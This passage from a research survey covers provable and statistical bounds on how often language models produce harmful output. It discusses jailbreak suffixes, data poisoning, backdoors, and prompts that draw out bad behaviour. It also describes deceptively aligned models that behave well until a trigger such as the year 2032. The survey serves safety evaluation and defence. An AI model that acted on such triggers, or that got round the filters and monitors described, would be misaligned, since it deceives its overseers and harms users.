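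They also certified a version meant to resemble attacks that add text at the end. They appended 20 repetitions of a padding string to each request and applied noise with m = 0.25 to everything after the first ten tokens. The Llama-3-8B detector tolerated an average of 6.57 replaced tokens with masking and 6.41 with random swaps. The certificate covers replacements inside the padded text, not added text, although an earlier abstract by Chen and colleagues described the 6.41 as a suffix length. The attacks used 20 tokens, well above these averages, so the proofs don't show how robust the randomised defences are against them.

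The certificates also depend heavily on the very low threshold. At m = 0.25, the masking formula can certify at most seven replaced tokens even if the detector flags all million copies, so an average of 6.57 is close to the maximum. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 in six of the tests without padding, the average fell to zero. A low threshold also requires many noisy copies in use. If the true probability is 4.6 in 100,000, it takes about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing even one flag. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts, but this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

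### A reference that never sees the prompt

A bound over all prompts needs no distance between prompts. Let M(y|x) be the probability that a system M gives output y to prompt x. Let G be a reference model, a second model that rarely produces forbidden output. G doesn't read the prompt, so its probability G(y) stays the same whatever the adversary writes. Suppose that for every prompt x and every output y,

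M(y|x) ≤ k·G(y).

Adding this up over all outputs y in the forbidden set F gives

M(F|x) = Σ M(y|x) ≤ k·Σ G(y) = k·G(F).

For any prompt, forbidden output is therefore at most k times as likely as under the reference model G. If G produces forbidden output with probability one in a billion and k is 1,000, the failure probability is at most one in a million, even for jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. The bound applies to each input separately, and the probability is over the system's random choice of output. The system may also abstain, which counts as safe. The chance of at least one failure grows with repeated attempts.

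A system that answers many different questions needs a large k. For each output y, k·G(y) has to be at least as high as M(y|x) at the prompt that makes y most likely. The probabilities G(y) add up to at most 1, so

k ≥ the sum over y of the highest M(y|x) for any prompt x.

For a system that only answers yes or no, k = 2 is enough. For a system that reliably gives a million different answers to a million questions, k must be at least a million. For the bound to be one in a million, G must then produce forbidden output with probability at most one in a trillion. Longer answers can differ from prompt to prompt in more ways, so k tends to grow exponentially with their length.

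### Domain certification

A chatbot with a narrow job is the natural place to use this inequality. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, combine a large language model L with a small guide model G, which they train only on text from the chatbot's domain. Their algorithm, VALID, uses rejection sampling:

1. Draw an answer y from L, and let N be its length in tokens.
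2. Return y if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(bN)·G(y), where the developer chooses b.
3. Otherwise draw again, and abstain after T failed attempts.

In one round, VALID returns y with probability L(y|x) if y passes the test, and never returns it otherwise. Either way, the probability is at most 2^(bN)·G(y). Adding up T rounds gives

M(y|x) ≤ T·2^(bN)·G(y).

The constant k is now T·2^(bN), which grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Emde and colleagues use an example to explain why this growth is necessary. Suppose L gives each token of a good answer a probability of 0.1, and the guide gives it 0.05. The ratio between the models doubles with every token, so a fixed limit would reject all long answers. For an off-topic answer, L might still give each token 0.1 while the guide gives it only 0.01, so the ratio grows tenfold per token. Setting b = 2 allows a factor of 4 per token, which accepts the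 good answer and rejects the off-topic one.

The bound on a single off-topic answer can still be tiny. In this example it is 0.04^N for T = 1, or about 1 in 10^14 for ten tokens. But the number of off-topic answers grows with length. If the guide gives each one a probability of 0.01^N, there can be up to 100^N of them, and their bounds could add up to 4^N, which is vacuous because it exceeds 1. Emde and colleagues call the sum over all forbidden answers intractable. They bound each forbidden answer separately and use a finite set of off-topic texts in place of F.

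The tests of VALID covered Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With b set to reject 10% of good answers, 95% of the off-topic texts in each domain had a bound below 1 in 10 billion. For medical questions, L had eight billion parameters and the guide had 184 million. L alone scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical questions. Requiring a bound of at most 1 in 100,000 on every off-topic test text reduced the score to 66.7%, and requiring 1 in 10 billion reduced it to 47.7%.

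These bounds are much less reassuring when added up. VALID separated medical from off-topic texts best at b = 5.35, where it rejected 99% of off-topic texts and only 1% of medical ones. At that setting, k for a 20-token answer is 2^107, or about 10^32. The bound on the total probability of off-topic answers of that length is therefore vacuous unless the guide produces them less than once in 10^32 draws, which no test could confirm. On this evidence, VALID is a good filter, but it doesn't yet give a useful bound on the total probability of failure.

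Emde and colleagues' advice to deployers has the same problem. For a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one answer per year from a chosen set of off-topic answers, they suggest limiting the probability of each answer in the set to about one in a billion. That is low enough if the set contains one answer, but if it contains 10,000, each needs a limit of about 3 in 10 trillion.

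The guide also checks only whether an answer resembles text from the domain. It doesn't take the question as input, so it can't detect that "Once a year" is a good reply to a question about tax returns but a terrible one to a question about showering. Emde and colleagues expect that it often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a fluent medical answer with the wrong dose could pass.

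### References that see the prompt

A reference that takes the prompt x as input can give a relevant answer, so the system can stay close to it with a much smaller k. The bound becomes k·G(F|x), where G(F|x) is the probability that the reference produces forbidden output on x. An adversary can raise this bound by finding a prompt that makes the reference more likely to produce forbidden output.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) introduced a bound of this type in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* to stop models from copying protected works in their training data. Both VALID and consensus sampling build on their work. For each work C, the reference is a model trained without access to C. A model is near access-free if, for every prompt and every such work, no output is more than 2^κ times as likely as under the reference for that work. Summing over all outputs that resemble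 C shows that the model is at most 2^κ times as likely to copy C as the reference is.

For long works, that probability is normally tiny. But if the prompt contains the whole text of C and an instruction to print it, the reference model prints it too, and the bound is vacuous. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable for copyright, because nobody blames a word processor for what its user pastes in. For safety, this is a poor result, because a harmful answer does harm even if another model would have given it.

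*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. The definition doesn't protect against a single prompt built from a work's uncopyrightable ideas, or against many prompts used together. If each answer can be 2^10 times as likely as under the reference model, 100 answers together can be 2^1,000 times as likely, enough to offset the improbability of reproducing a passage with 1,000 bits of information.

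Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from n models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the n models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the n models gives y.
3. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these, divided by the average of all n.
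4. Otherwise start again, and abstain after R failed rounds.

Each round draws y with probability equal to the average of the probabilities that the n models assign to it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability in step 3 cancels that average, so each round returns y with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of those probabilities. This is at most the average over the s safe models. Over R rounds, the probability of returning a forbidden output is therefore at most R times the safe models' average probability of producing one, even if an adversary completely controls the other n − s models.

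Unlike VALID's constant, R doesn't have to grow with the length of the output for the safety bound to hold, but long outputs can make the algorithm abstain more often. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, so 44 rounds bring the probability of abstention below 1%. With an overlap of one in a million, reaching the same level takes about nine million rounds, and the limit on the probability of forbidden output is then nine million times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long answers.

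One experiment tested consensus sampling on images with hidden messages. Two sources sampled normally from the same image generator, and a third used that generator to hide a fictitious card number in each picture. Picking a source at random gives a picture with a hidden number one time in three. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned such a picture, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy, because the two safe sources were identical and the third gave its own picture a probability of 1. It was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends to 12%.

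*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a follow-up algorithm that abstains less. In one version, the system flips a coin after R failed rounds and half the time returns a candidate it had rejected. This gives up the guarantee that the rejection step provided. For example, if there are three models and one round, and the single unsafe model always gives an output that the others never would, consensus sampling never returns this output, but the coin-flipping version returns it one time in six.

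Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor succeeds only if an adversary plants the same trigger in more than n − s models, whereas a jailbreak can work on all the models at once. If a prompt makes every safe model fail 10% of the time, four rounds give a limit of 40% on the chance of failure.

### Can a prompt bring out any behaviour?

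Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem that seems to rule out bounds over all prompts. They assume that one can write a language model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly and P₊ behaves well. They also assume that the two are distinguishable: on average, each new sentence drawn from P₋ provides at least a fixed amount β of evidence that it came from P₋ and not from P₊. If α is above zero, however small, there is a prompt that makes the model behave almost as badly as P₋.

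The mechanism is Bayes' rule. The model continues a prompt according to its conditional distribution, which reweights the two parts by the probability each assigns to the prompt. The odds in favour of P₋ start at α/(1 − α), and each sentence in the style of P₋ multiplies them by about e^β. With α at one in a million and β = 1, about 14 such sentences bring the odds to even, and 21 bring them to a thousand to one. Training that cuts α to one in a trillion raises the number needed for even odds only to 28. Safety training therefore gives little protection against long prompts if it makes bad behaviour rare without removing it.

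Wolf and colleagues prove related results for models with a protective instruction at the start of the prompt, and for systems that draw several answers and return the best-behaved one. If a prompt makes nearly every answer bad, the best of those drawn is probably bad too.

The theorem doesn't apply to VALID because it assumes that a system's output follows the language model's conditional distribution, and VALID's output doesn't. Suppose an adversary finds a prompt that makes L give a particular forbidden answer with near certainty. The prompt doesn't change the answer's probability under the guide, so the test rejects the answer and VALID eventually abstains. Forbidden outputs can still have a non-zero probability, but no prompt can raise it above k·G(F). This bound requires an assumption that Wolf and colleagues don't make, that a guide with a small enough G(F) exists. VALID also doesn't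 guarantee an answer to every prompt.

Near access-freeness and consensus sampling also change the output distribution, but the safe models they use as references still respond to the prompt. If each safe model is a mixture with a small bad part, Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to each of them, and a prompt that brings out the bad part in all of them makes the bound useless. Avoiding this requires safe models whose bad behaviour stays rare on every prompt, and the same theorem proves that ordinary mixtures lack this property.

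The mixture assumption can also be challenged. Almost any distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem requires a bad part that stays distinguishable however long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues offer supporting experiments on LLaMA models, including misaligning prompts built by the method in their proof. The theorem is therefore a serious warning about models used without an outside check, but it doesn't prove that every rare failure has a prompt that triggers it.

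### Altered training data

An adversary who can change a model's training data can attack it without an unusual prompt. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify generated text against such attacks by splitting the training data into separate parts and training one model on each. The models vote on every token. Changing one training example affects only one model, so it changes at most one vote. If the winning token leads by at least 2r + 1 votes, changing r examples cannot change which token wins.

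This rule certifies stability, meaning the output stays the same. Many changes to a text are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also define validity, which requires only that the adversary can't produce a particular harmful output. Their algorithm finds the smallest number of votes an adversary must move to make a chosen harmful token win. In a longer text, the votes on later tokens depend on the earlier ones, so the algorithm checks each harmful token as if the harmful tokens before it were already there.

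In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker trained models to choose among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a model with one billion parameters, and the copies voted on which tool to call. For the median test prompt, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool, which is close to the maximum of about 250 that 500 votes can certify. The system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, so many of the certified choices were wrong. The model without this training chose correctly 40% of the time. Running all 500 models in turn took 150 seconds per answer on one graphics card, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

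Certificates were weaker for models trained on human preferences between answers, where Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 parts. Against nine altered examples, they could rule out the first token of the harmful answer on 26% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model. The same nine changes can't attack every prompt equally well, so Ghitu and Wicker also proved a bound for batches of 100 prompts. Any one attack of that size must leave between 93% and 99% of first tokens safe.

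These certificates are stated in terms of the number of altered examples, not the probability of harm. To get a failure probability from the tool-calling result, a developer would need an upper bound on the probability that an adversary has altered 249 or more examples. The certificates also hold only for the prompts that Ghitu and Wicker checked. An adversary who writes a new prompt can mislead all 500 models without touching the training data.

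## 2025 and 2026: the probability of harmful output at a given prompt

Bounds that hold for every prompt are mostly loose, or depend on assumptions about how attacks behave. Some researchers therefore fix one prompt x and bound p(x), the probability that the model answers it harmfully. The only randomness is in how the model samples tokens.

One safe answer is weak evidence that p(x) is small, because even if p(x) is 5%, the first answer is safe 95% of the time. Many tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same answer every time. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models that, under greedy decoding, refused all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. In a small sample of likely continuations, the harmful ones had a total probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B and 0.002 for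 Llama-3.1-8B.

The exact value of p(x) is a sum over all harmful answers y:

p(x) = Σ P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × P(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

One run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token, so the probability of any single answer is easy to calculate. But a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can give more than 10^165 different 32-token answers, so nobody can add up all their probabilities.

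A lower bound on p(x), the probability of harmful output at prompt x, can prove that a model is unsafe. For example, if p(x) is at least 9%, the model breaks any limit below 9%. A safety guarantee requires an upper bound, because p(x) may be high even when its lower bound is low.

### BEAVER: bounds from both sides

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate both bounds with certainty, using a judge, a program that labels each finished answer harmful or harmless. BEAVER works as follows:

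1. Start with the empty answer, which has probability 1 and is undecided.
2. Take the undecided answer with the highest probability. If it is finished, the judge labels it. If it is unfinished, run the model once and replace it with all its one-token extensions.
3. Update the bounds. The lower bound on p(x) is the total probability of the answers labelled harmful, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those labelled harmless.
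4. Stop when every undecided answer has a probability of at most ε, or when the budget runs out.

The extensions of an unfinished answer have the same total probability as the answer itself, so the bounds hold after every step.

In Wadhwa and colleagues' example, a model answers a request to list files by writing a computer command, and any command that deletes files or changes permissions counts as harmful. With ε = 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight runs of the model. By then it has found harmless commands with a total probability of 0.58 and a harmful one with probability 0.09, so p(x) lies between 9% and 42%. The gap between these bounds is much larger than ε because many undecided answers, each with probability below ε, can have a large total probability.

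Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can reach a given ε in fewer runs. They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of harm: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. For each kind of harm, they used 300 prompts that combined a request with an adversarial instruction, such as an order not to refuse. The table gives the toxicity results, restated as probabilities of harm.

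| Model | Average bounds on harm | Prompts proved above 10% | Prompts proved at or below 10% | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.2% to 31.6% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.4% to 43.4% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.6% to 99.6% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.3% to 96.9% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.3% to 97.8% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

On insecure code, BEAVER left 694 of the 1,500 combinations of model and prompt undecided. It did best on email addresses, which are short and for which the model has few likely answers. It needed 15 to 26 runs per prompt on that task, and the average gap between the bounds was at most 4.3 percentage points. With 32 prompts running at once, a prompt took 3.5 seconds for email addresses and about two minutes for the other tasks. All 300 prompts of a task took less than 25 minutes on one H100 graphics card, or two for the largest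 model.

These results prove that several of the models are unsafe under adversarial instructions. They are much less useful for proving safety, because Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe even if 10% of the answers are harmful. To save time, BEAVER also drops the least likely tokens and counts them as undecided. The dropped probability averaged 1.8% for toxicity and 2.4% for code, so with these settings the upper bound on harm can't average less than those figures.

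For Qwen3-4B on code, each tenfold reduction in ε took about 5.3 times as many runs and shrank the gap to about 62% of its previous size. The average gap was still 15% after about 6,100 runs per prompt. If both trends continued, and BEAVER dropped fewer tokens, shrinking the gap to 1% would take around 80 million runs per prompt.

Counting takes far less computation in such cases. If none of 460 sampled answers is harmful, p(x) is at most 1% at 99% confidence, and sampling 460 answers of 32 tokens takes about 15,000 runs. Counting also works well when harm is common. If seven of ten sampled answers are toxic, p(x) is almost certainly above 10%, because a model at or below 10% would produce that many toxic answers less than once in 100,000 times.

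Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as a sampling method did. But their sampling method adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct answers it has drawn instead of making a statistical estimate, so it is much weaker than an ordinary count of harmful samples. BEAVER's real advantages are that its bounds need no confidence level and that it is very fast when a model has only a few likely answers.

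### Steering the search towards harm

BEAVER starts with the likeliest answers, so it may never reach very rare harmful ones. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, steer the search towards them:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. Feed them to the model under test and record its activations, the numbers that its layers calculate. The harmful average minus the harmless average gives a direction associated with harm.
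2. Score each partial answer by how closely its activations match this direction, multiplied by its probability.
3. Extend the partial answer with the highest score by its K likeliest next tokens.
4. If the judge labels an extension harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it.

Half of the budget goes to this search and half to completing the most promising partial answers. The total is a valid lower bound on p(x) because no answer is counted twice, provided that an answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. The direction only determines where to search, so a bad direction lowers the bound but does not make it invalid.

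In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, their search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on p(x), the probability of a harmful answer. Ordinary sampling with the same budget produced no harmful answers, which put p(x) between zero and 5.2% at 95% confidence. The search proved that the model can give a harmful answer, but left a wide gap between the lower bound and the 5.2% upper bound. Each experiment, including all its settings, took around an hour on one H100.

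The guided search is most useful when sampling finds no harmful output, because its lower bound can be far below the true probability and depends heavily on K. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for ways to rob a bank, the search gave a lower bound of 4 in a billion, while counting harmful answers in a sample gave an estimate of 2.4%. For the prompt about the explosive, raising K from 10 to 20 raised the same model's bound from about 10^−17 to 2 in 10 million.

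Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. BEAVER proved more prompts risky for both models on both tasks, and the largest gap was 47 prompts to 20. But a prompt counted as risky only if the probability of harm was above 10%, so the comparison didn't cover the rare harms for which guided search is most useful.

### A small tree of likely continuations

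Kapoor and colleagues look only at the first eight tokens of the answer. At each step they keep the most likely tokens until these hold 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two. This gives at most 256 continuations, and generating them takes up to 255 runs of the model in eight batches. Another language model labels each continuation, and Kapoor and colleagues add up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

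This total gives no upper bound on harm, because the method doesn't examine the branches it discards. Even if the two most likely tokens, which it keeps, held 99% of the probability at every step, the kept branches would hold only 0.99^8, or 92.3%, after eight steps. The other 7.7% could all be harmful, and the unexamined share grows when the two tokens hold less than 99%. The figure of 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B therefore doesn't prove that its harmful answers are rare.

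It isn't a strict lower bound for whole answers either, because eight tokens are only about six words, and an answer that starts by agreeing to help may still end in a refusal. Conversely, several of the harmful answers that Nazeri and colleagues found opened with a warning but then gave the information.

The tree's total predicts harm reasonably well. Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 requests with 18 standard jailbreak templates and sampled 100 full answers for each of the 540 combinations. The rank correlation between the total and the measured share of harmful answers was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model. Using the tree to pick a template for each request made attacks 2.6 to 7.4 times as successful as picking one at random. The method is therefore a good way to decide which prompts to test more thoroughly.

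### Temperature, answer length and the judge

A developer can change p(x) by changing the temperature T, without changing the model. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a harmful token has a probability of 1% at T = 1 and a harmless token has the other 99%. At T = 0.5 the harmful token's probability falls to 0.01%, and at T = 2 it rises to 9%. If the harmful token is the more likely of the two, lowering the temperature makes harm more likely.

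Wadhwa and colleagues repeated their code test on Qwen3-4B at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Prompts proved above 10% | Prompts proved at or below 10% | Undecided | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 53 | 144 | 1,134 |
| 0.75 | 102 | 100 | 98 | 894 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 148 | 54 | 531 |
| Greedy decoding | 85 | 215 | 0 | 27 |

Lower temperatures concentrate probability on fewer answers, which makes verification easier. But the proof covers only the temperature tested, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it at a different temperature.

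Some changes to decoding are easier to account for. Many services use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, rescaling makes each token at most 1/0.9 times as likely, so a 32-token answer becomes at most about 29 times as likely. Multiplying an upper bound on the probability of harm under the full distribution by about 29 therefore gives an upper bound under top-p sampling.

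Wadhwa and colleagues limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens, so their upper bounds don't cover harm that comes later. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, which is too many to explore this way, so they sampled 50 chains of reasoning per prompt and bounded the probability of harm in the answer that followed each one. In one model, 49% of the chains whose draft code passed the security check led to an answer with more than a 10% chance of failing it. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line.

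All these probabilities concern the judge's label, which may be wrong. The true probability of harm satisfies

Pr[harm] ≤ Pr[judge flags the answer] + Pr[answer is harmful but not flagged].

If the judge misses harmful answers that make up 0.1% of the output, no verifier that relies on it can guarantee a harm probability below 0.1%. The judge's settings also matter. When Wadhwa and colleagues raised the score at which their judge calls a text toxic from 0.4 to 0.8, the number of prompts proved risky for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201 out of 318.

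A lower bound can be too high if the judge flags harmless answers. Nazeri and colleagues mostly used lists of forbidden words as judges, and one of the flagged recipes, for nitroglycerin, listed the same compound under another name as an ingredient. People can check a lower bound by reading the flagged answers, which the search returns. An upper bound is much harder to check because the judge has to be right about every answer it passed.

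### From tested prompts to a distribution of prompts

A bound on p(x) covers only one prompt. To cover more, one can define a distribution over prompts, sample from it and test the model on each sample. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing such distributions. A program might link related questions in a graph and turn random paths through the graph into conversations. The language uses Clopper-Pearson intervals to bound how often the model misbehaves on prompts from the distribution.

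Chaudhary and colleagues ran BEAVER on prompts drawn this way and concluded, at 95% confidence, that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. They also found that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, gives unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. Because both figures are lower bounds on harm, they are strong evidence against using these models in those settings.

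Intervals from a few hundred prompts are wide. Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to prove that Qwen3-4B was risky on 103 of 300 code prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 29% to 40% for the share of prompts that BEAVER can prove risky. The true share of risky prompts may be higher than 40%, because BEAVER left 143 of the 300 undecided.

A guarantee requires averaging the upper bounds on harm instead. For Qwen3-4B and toxicity, these bounds averaged 31.6% over 300 random prompts. Hoeffding's inequality adds 7.1 percentage points for sampling error, so the average probability of toxic output over the whole distribution is at most about 39% at 95% confidence. Better verification of each prompt could lower this figure, but the sample size limits how far. Even if BEAVER proved a limit of one in a million for all 300 prompts, up to 1.5% of the distribution could still lack such a limit at 99%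 confidence, and the average probability of harm could be as high as 1.5%.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a large deployment

A company may test thousands of prompts before release and then receive billions from users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from results on the smaller set to the larger one. They estimate the probability of harm at each test prompt, in some cases by sampling many answers. They then plot the highest probabilities against the number of prompts on log-log axes and extend the trend (Anthropic, *Forecasting rare behaviors*).

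For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts causes harm with probability 10^−9, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10^−6. The exponent's magnitude has fallen by a third, from 9 to 6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts causes harm with probability 10^−4, and the riskiest of a million with probability of about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably show no harm, even though the forecast risk at a million prompts is serious.

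Estimating such small probabilities takes many sampled answers. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, reduce the number by blending the model's token scores with those of a variant that has had less safety training. They estimated how often Qwen3-4B shows rare harmful behaviours using a thirtieth of the usual number of answers. Unlike BEAVER's bounds, their estimates are not proven.

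The forecast also assumes that the trend continues and that deployment prompts resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model whether the test set captures the riskiest prompts, and that their forecasts lack uncertainty estimates. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the forecast usually overstates the risk, which is the safer error. It understates the risk when users send a rare kind of high-risk prompt that the test set lacks.

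Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always causes harm. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the phrase, and results on the other prompts wouldn't reveal it. In a million prompts from users, it would appear about ten times. The same paper proposes training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. The training greatly reduced forecast error in two small experiments, a password game and a simple grid world, but it can't guarantee that no such phrase exists.

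### When the adversary writes the prompt

An adversary can look for the worst prompt instead of drawing one at random. When Kapoor and colleagues chose the worst of 18 jailbreak templates for each request, the probability of harmful output in their trees rose from 0.004 to about 0.91 for two Qwen models, and from 0.002 to 0.144 for Llama-3.1-8B. An average over ordinary requests would have shown almost no sign of this.

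A certificate for a distribution of prompts doesn't cover an adversary who can pick the rarest prompts, because the density-ratio condition then gives no useful limit. Extrapolation has the same weakness, because it forecasts the worst of many ordinary prompts rather than the worst prompt anyone could write.

Domain certification lacks a bound on the guide model's total probability of forbidden output, which BEAVER could in principle supply. For 20-token medical answers, that bound would have to be below about 1 in 10^32, but BEAVER's upper bounds on longer answers are still in the percent range.

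## 2024 to 2026: rare catastrophic failures and checks at run time

Developers who can't prove that no bad prompt exists can still search for bad prompts and train the model on the ones they find, which is called adversarial training. From about 2018, some AI safety researchers hoped that this method, perhaps combined with others, could make catastrophic behaviour acceptably rare.

### Training on the failures one can find

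In 2018 Paul Christiano described three techniques for getting good behaviour in the worst case. Adversarial training uses a second system to look for inputs that cause a catastrophe. Verification is an attempt to prove that no such inputs exist. Transparency means examining the model's internals to see when it would fail. He thought each was incomplete alone. To illustrate the weakness of search, he assumed that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A deployment that runs 1,000 times as long as the search would then encounter about ten failures that the search missed.

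Some inputs can't be written down in advance at all. RSA-2048 is a large number whose prime factors nobody has published. A model could behave well until it reads those factors and then turn harmful. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but no tester can produce them. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) therefore asks the adversary only to describe a situation, and splits the risk into two factors:

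Pr[the situation arises and the model misbehaves] = Pr[the situation arises] × Pr[the model misbehaves, given the situation].

If there is a 10% chance that someone publishes the factors while the model is in use, and a 90% chance that the model then misbehaves, the risk is 9%, even though the model passes every test. Someone has to estimate the 90% without running the model on such an input. Hubinger would give this task to a more capable overseer with tools for inspecting the model. Even a perfect overseer could not put an upper bound on the total risk by checking situations one at a time, because 1,000 separate situations with a risk of 0.01% each can add up to 10%.

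Hubinger also considers a model that misbehaves at random, with no trigger. Suppose it behaves well on n independent training inputs and then receives m more in deployment. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is m/(n + m + 1). After a million training inputs without a failure, the chance of a failure in the first million deployment inputs is about 50%. The risk is small only if the model receives far fewer inputs in deployment than in training, but companies run successful models on far more.

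Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, tried adversarial training on a deliberately simple task (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022). Its researchers had a language model continue short stories and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. People used a software tool to help find injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained the classifier on these examples. Filtering cut the share of continuations with injuries from 2.4% to about 0.002%.

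The gain came from setting a very strict threshold. Adversarial training did not lower the failure rate on randomly drawn stories, and the result fell short of the original aim, a system with no failures that anyone could find. The one-in-50,000 figure is also an average over stories like those in the training set, so it does not bound how often an attacker could cause a failure.

### The case for estimating what nobody can find

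A catastrophe whose probability is too low for any test to detect can still happen in a large enough deployment. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that developers need to estimate such probabilities without finding an input that causes a failure.

It is mainly concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful goals behaves well while it suspects a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model would probably misjudge its situation occasionally and act too early. If it does so once in a trillion inputs, no test will catch it. But the probability that a harmless model would carry out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident might be 10^−40, so an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a million would still be enough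 to distinguish the two models.

The proposal starts with a distribution over inputs and estimates the distribution of activations it produces in each layer in turn, through to the output. The last layers are a second program, the catastrophe detector, which outputs 1 for a catastrophe. The simplest version models each layer's activations as a Gaussian with matching averages and correlations. Unlike the large-deviation method, this approach does not require finding the most likely failure.

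In the Center's example, the detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once, and a separate feature of the model drives each direction. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs and the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01^20, or 10^−40. The weakness of this estimate is that it assumes independence, since the probability would be 1% if the 20 features always occurred together.

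The Alignment Research Center gives its own example of this failure. A network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. Its second layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance that the network outputs 1. If the network compared 40 such functions and needed all of them to agree, the estimate would be about one in a trillion for an event that is certain. Partly for this reason, the Center calls the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed and presents it as a way to explain the problem.

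### What the tests found

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. In place of a catastrophe, it used a harmless event, which was the model's top prediction being a particular token. The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The model always picked its top token, so all the randomness was in the input.

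They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities and chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each method 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs a certain token exactly when the input contains a particular word, and one input in a million contains that word. Sampling from a distribution where half the inputs contain the word produces the token in half the draws. Each of those inputs is 500,000 times as common as in the original distribution, so dividing one half by 500,000 gives the correct probability, one in a million. Finding the right distribution is difficult,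 and Wu and Hilton adapted a known jailbreak search to find one.

Their main alternative split each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and treated the parts as independent. Any first part could then be paired with any second part, which turned 65,536 observed vectors into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate was the share of these synthetic vectors that would produce the target token.

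Importance sampling, which searches for failures, performed best. The activation method came second, and a cruder method that fitted a normal distribution to the token's score did barely better than guessing a constant. The Center hopes the activation approach will replace searching for failures, but searching worked better in these tests, which used models with at most four layers.

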